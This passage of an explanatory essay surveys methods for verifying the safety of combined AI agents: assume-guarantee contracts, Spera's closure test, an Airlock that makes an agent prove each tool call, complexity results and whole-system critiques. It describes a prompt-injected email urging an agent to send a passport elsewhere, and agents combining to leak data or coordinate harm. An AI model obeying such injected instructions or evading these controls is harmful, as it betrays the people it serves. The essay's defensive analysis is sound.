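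An engineer can't drop the assumption, because agent 1's check would then have to allow for a neighbour that supplies u₂, and it would fail.

The theorem therefore shows the flaw in testing an agent alone, calling it safe without recording what the test assumed, and then connecting it to others. It doesn't refute assume-guarantee reasoning. Neither agent in the example violates its guarantee, as Spera points out, but each breaks the other's assumption, and a proof by contracts has to check the assumptions too.

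Contracts can also permit combinations that Spera's method would reject. The shop's records agent could guarantee that it never passes customer data to the email agent, and ordinary software could enforce this by leaving out the connection between them, which would make the pair safe. Spera's test pools the capabilities of every agent in the group, so it would still report a possible leak unless someone had listed the connection as a further requirement for a leak.

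### When anyone can join

Spera replies that assume-guarantee reasoning verifies a fixed combination of parts, while the paper's method is meant for a set of capabilities that keeps growing.

Xiao and colleagues describe an agent's assumption as what its environment must supply, but Agent 1's assumption is about what the environment must not supply, so it covers every other agent and tool there. Engineers can check such an assumption on a chip because the design is a closed system, and they know every block before the chip is made. An agent that deals with other companies' agents over the internet is part of an open system, where new agents and tools can arrive after the check. Nobody can list in advance what these will be able to supply, and there is no design to examine yet, so no proof can discharge the assumption.

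A system's operator could repeat the check whenever something new arrives. Spera shows that when a new rule appears, computing one closure is enough to tell whether the system is still safe. But the operator must control who joins and know what each newcomer can do, which in effect means running a series of closed systems. The capabilities of a general model are also hard to list.

Spera's method, like a contract, can miss harms that nobody has anticipated. It needs a list of the joint dependencies, and if the list omits that u₁ and u₂ together provide f, the method will report that the pair is safe. A program can extract dependencies from records of past sessions, but those records contain only combinations that have already occurred.

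Another approach is to control every connection between an agent and the outside world, so that it matters less who else is there. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock and can reach the outside only through the tools in its contract. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. With each tool call, the agent must supply a proof in Lean that the call keeps to these terms however the outside world responds. If an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, the agent can't prove that this is allowed, so the call doesn't run, even if the email hasn't been recognised as an attack.

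The guarantee holds for any agent, but it relies on assumptions about the services behind the tools. Ciliberto and colleagues ask the parties to decide how to deal with each one:

| Treatment | Example |
|---|---|
| Prove it | The payment routine records every instruction before sending it |
| Name a party who answers for it | The hotel honours a reservation |
| Reduce the risk by tests, checks or monitoring | The routine compares a service's response with the request before recording it |
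| Accept the risk | The terms may not cover everything the parties wanted to prevent |

Where a proof is impossible, an open system can rely on a named party being responsible for failures. The hotel has a reason to keep its promise if it must pay compensation for breaking it. But it may still break the promise, and Ciliberto and colleagues stress that accepting responsibility for a failure doesn't replace evidence that the service works.

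Terms that each look sensible can also combine badly. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring that their dates match. Every call could then satisfy the contract and still leave the family with bookings they can't use together. The paper covers only one agent under one contract, so it doesn't show what several such agents could do together.

### What it costs to check a group

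*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. It reports that combining agents makes verification a harder kind of problem. If one agent is a finite state machine, model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the machine. For several agents running side by side, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions. Such problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

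This result concerns finite-state programs that run at the same time, so it should apply to the blocks of a chip as well as to AI. Chip engineers call the problem state explosion. The result describes the worst case, and contracts on chips have often been useful because a particular design was easier to check than that.

Engineers can also ask what a group of agents could force to happen, whatever everyone else does. If all the agents can see the whole state of the system, a program can answer this in polynomial time for questions written in the simpler of two standard logics. If each agent sees only part of the state and remembers everything it has seen, the question is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. Dantas and colleagues consider partial information the realistic case, because language-model agents don't see each other's reasoning. Perfect memory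 is less realistic. With a fixed limit on memory, each agent has only finitely many strategies, so a program could in principle try them all. Engineers can avoid the question if they can prove that a harm is impossible whatever the agents do.

The survey found no general framework for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents part by part. Only two of the 38 studies verified systems of several agents, and both merged the agents into a single state machine. Dantas and colleagues propose assume-guarantee contracts between agents, but they consider it an open challenge to adapt these contracts to language models, whose outputs vary. The survey may have overlooked a suitable method, because a single reviewer selected the studies and a later check found 11 relevant records that had been missed. However, ContrAgent also leaves groups of agents to future work, and the shields for robots still require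 a search through joint states.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no list of agents approved one by one can settle which pairs are safe. This result does not apply to contracts, because a contract also states which neighbours an agent can safely be combined with. A list could still ensure that every pair on it is safe by admitting only agents that are safe with any neighbour, but it would leave out many agents that are safe with only some neighbours.

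Franco and Gershenson also show that a program can decide whether a whole system is safe if every agent has limited memory and running time, and if the program can recognise a dangerous action. As with chips, the check may take far too long.

### People and institutions as parts of the system

All these results treat a system as a set of programs. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety is a property only of the whole system, which includes the people, organisations and incentives around the software. It draws on decades of disaster research, which found that accidents can happen when no component has failed. The faulty protocol between two clusters of the Core i7 is a small example of this.

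One example is a model that American health-care providers used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and it could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

Boeing's 737 MAX-8 is another case. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways, which nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. In contract terms, Boeing reused a component without checking its assumptions in the new surroundings. But according to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress much of the safety work, and a contract doesn't remove that pressure.

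Contract theorists concede much of this. John Rushby, who had verified McMillan's circular rule, considered whether regulators could certify parts of an aircraft separately instead of the aircraft as a whole. His paper *Modular Certification* (2001) uses Concorde's tyres as a counterexample. In normal operation, the tyres affect the rest of the aircraft through the wheels and through the heat they give off when they fold away after take-off. An engineer listing these interfaces would have left out the fuel tanks, which a disintegrating tyre can pierce. Rushby concludes that "modular certification, construed in its most general form, is infeasible".

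Rushby then proposes a narrower method, for programs that share computers in one particular aircraft. It needs an architecture that separates the programs, so that a failed program can't damage another's memory or take its computing time. A failed program can then affect the others only by supplying wrong data or doing its job badly, and contracts can describe both.

Each program also needs contracts for abnormal conditions. For example, the thrust reverser normally uses data from the engine controller, but it must do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt. Rushby arranges the guarantees in levels to keep one failure from setting off a series of worse ones. Level 0 is normal operation, and the guarantees are weaker at higher levels. If a program's own faults are no worse than level 3 and its neighbours keep their guarantees for level 3 or better, the program must also keep its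 own guarantees for level 3 or better. A program also shouldn't wait for an acknowledgement from another program, which may have failed.

In slides for a later talk, *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby adds that engineers must look for interfaces they have overlooked or never intended. Two programs may interact through the machine they both control or a resource they share. Similarly, even if the shop's agents have no direct connection, the records agent might save a customer's details in a file that the email agent later reads, or an employee might copy the details from one agent to the other.

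Regulators were cautious about the approach. In his slides *Compositional Certification*, Rushby knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certified only aircraft, engines and propellers. The slides also list systems whose composition changes as a difficulty, which is the problem of open systems again.

Rushby's method and the whole-system view are compatible if they are used for different jobs. Someone has to study the whole aircraft, or the whole shop with its staff and customers, to find out which outcomes to forbid and how the parts can affect each other. Engineers can then use contracts to divide the work of proving that the software avoids those outcomes, but the contracts can't show that the study found every such outcome or interaction.

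Contracts also protect only the interests written into them. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement may serve its parties and harm other people, and that unbreakable commitments could make threats more credible or help agents coordinate to do harm. They suggest that some contracts might need outside approval before an Airlock enforces them, and they write that it is up to institutions to decide which agreements to permit.
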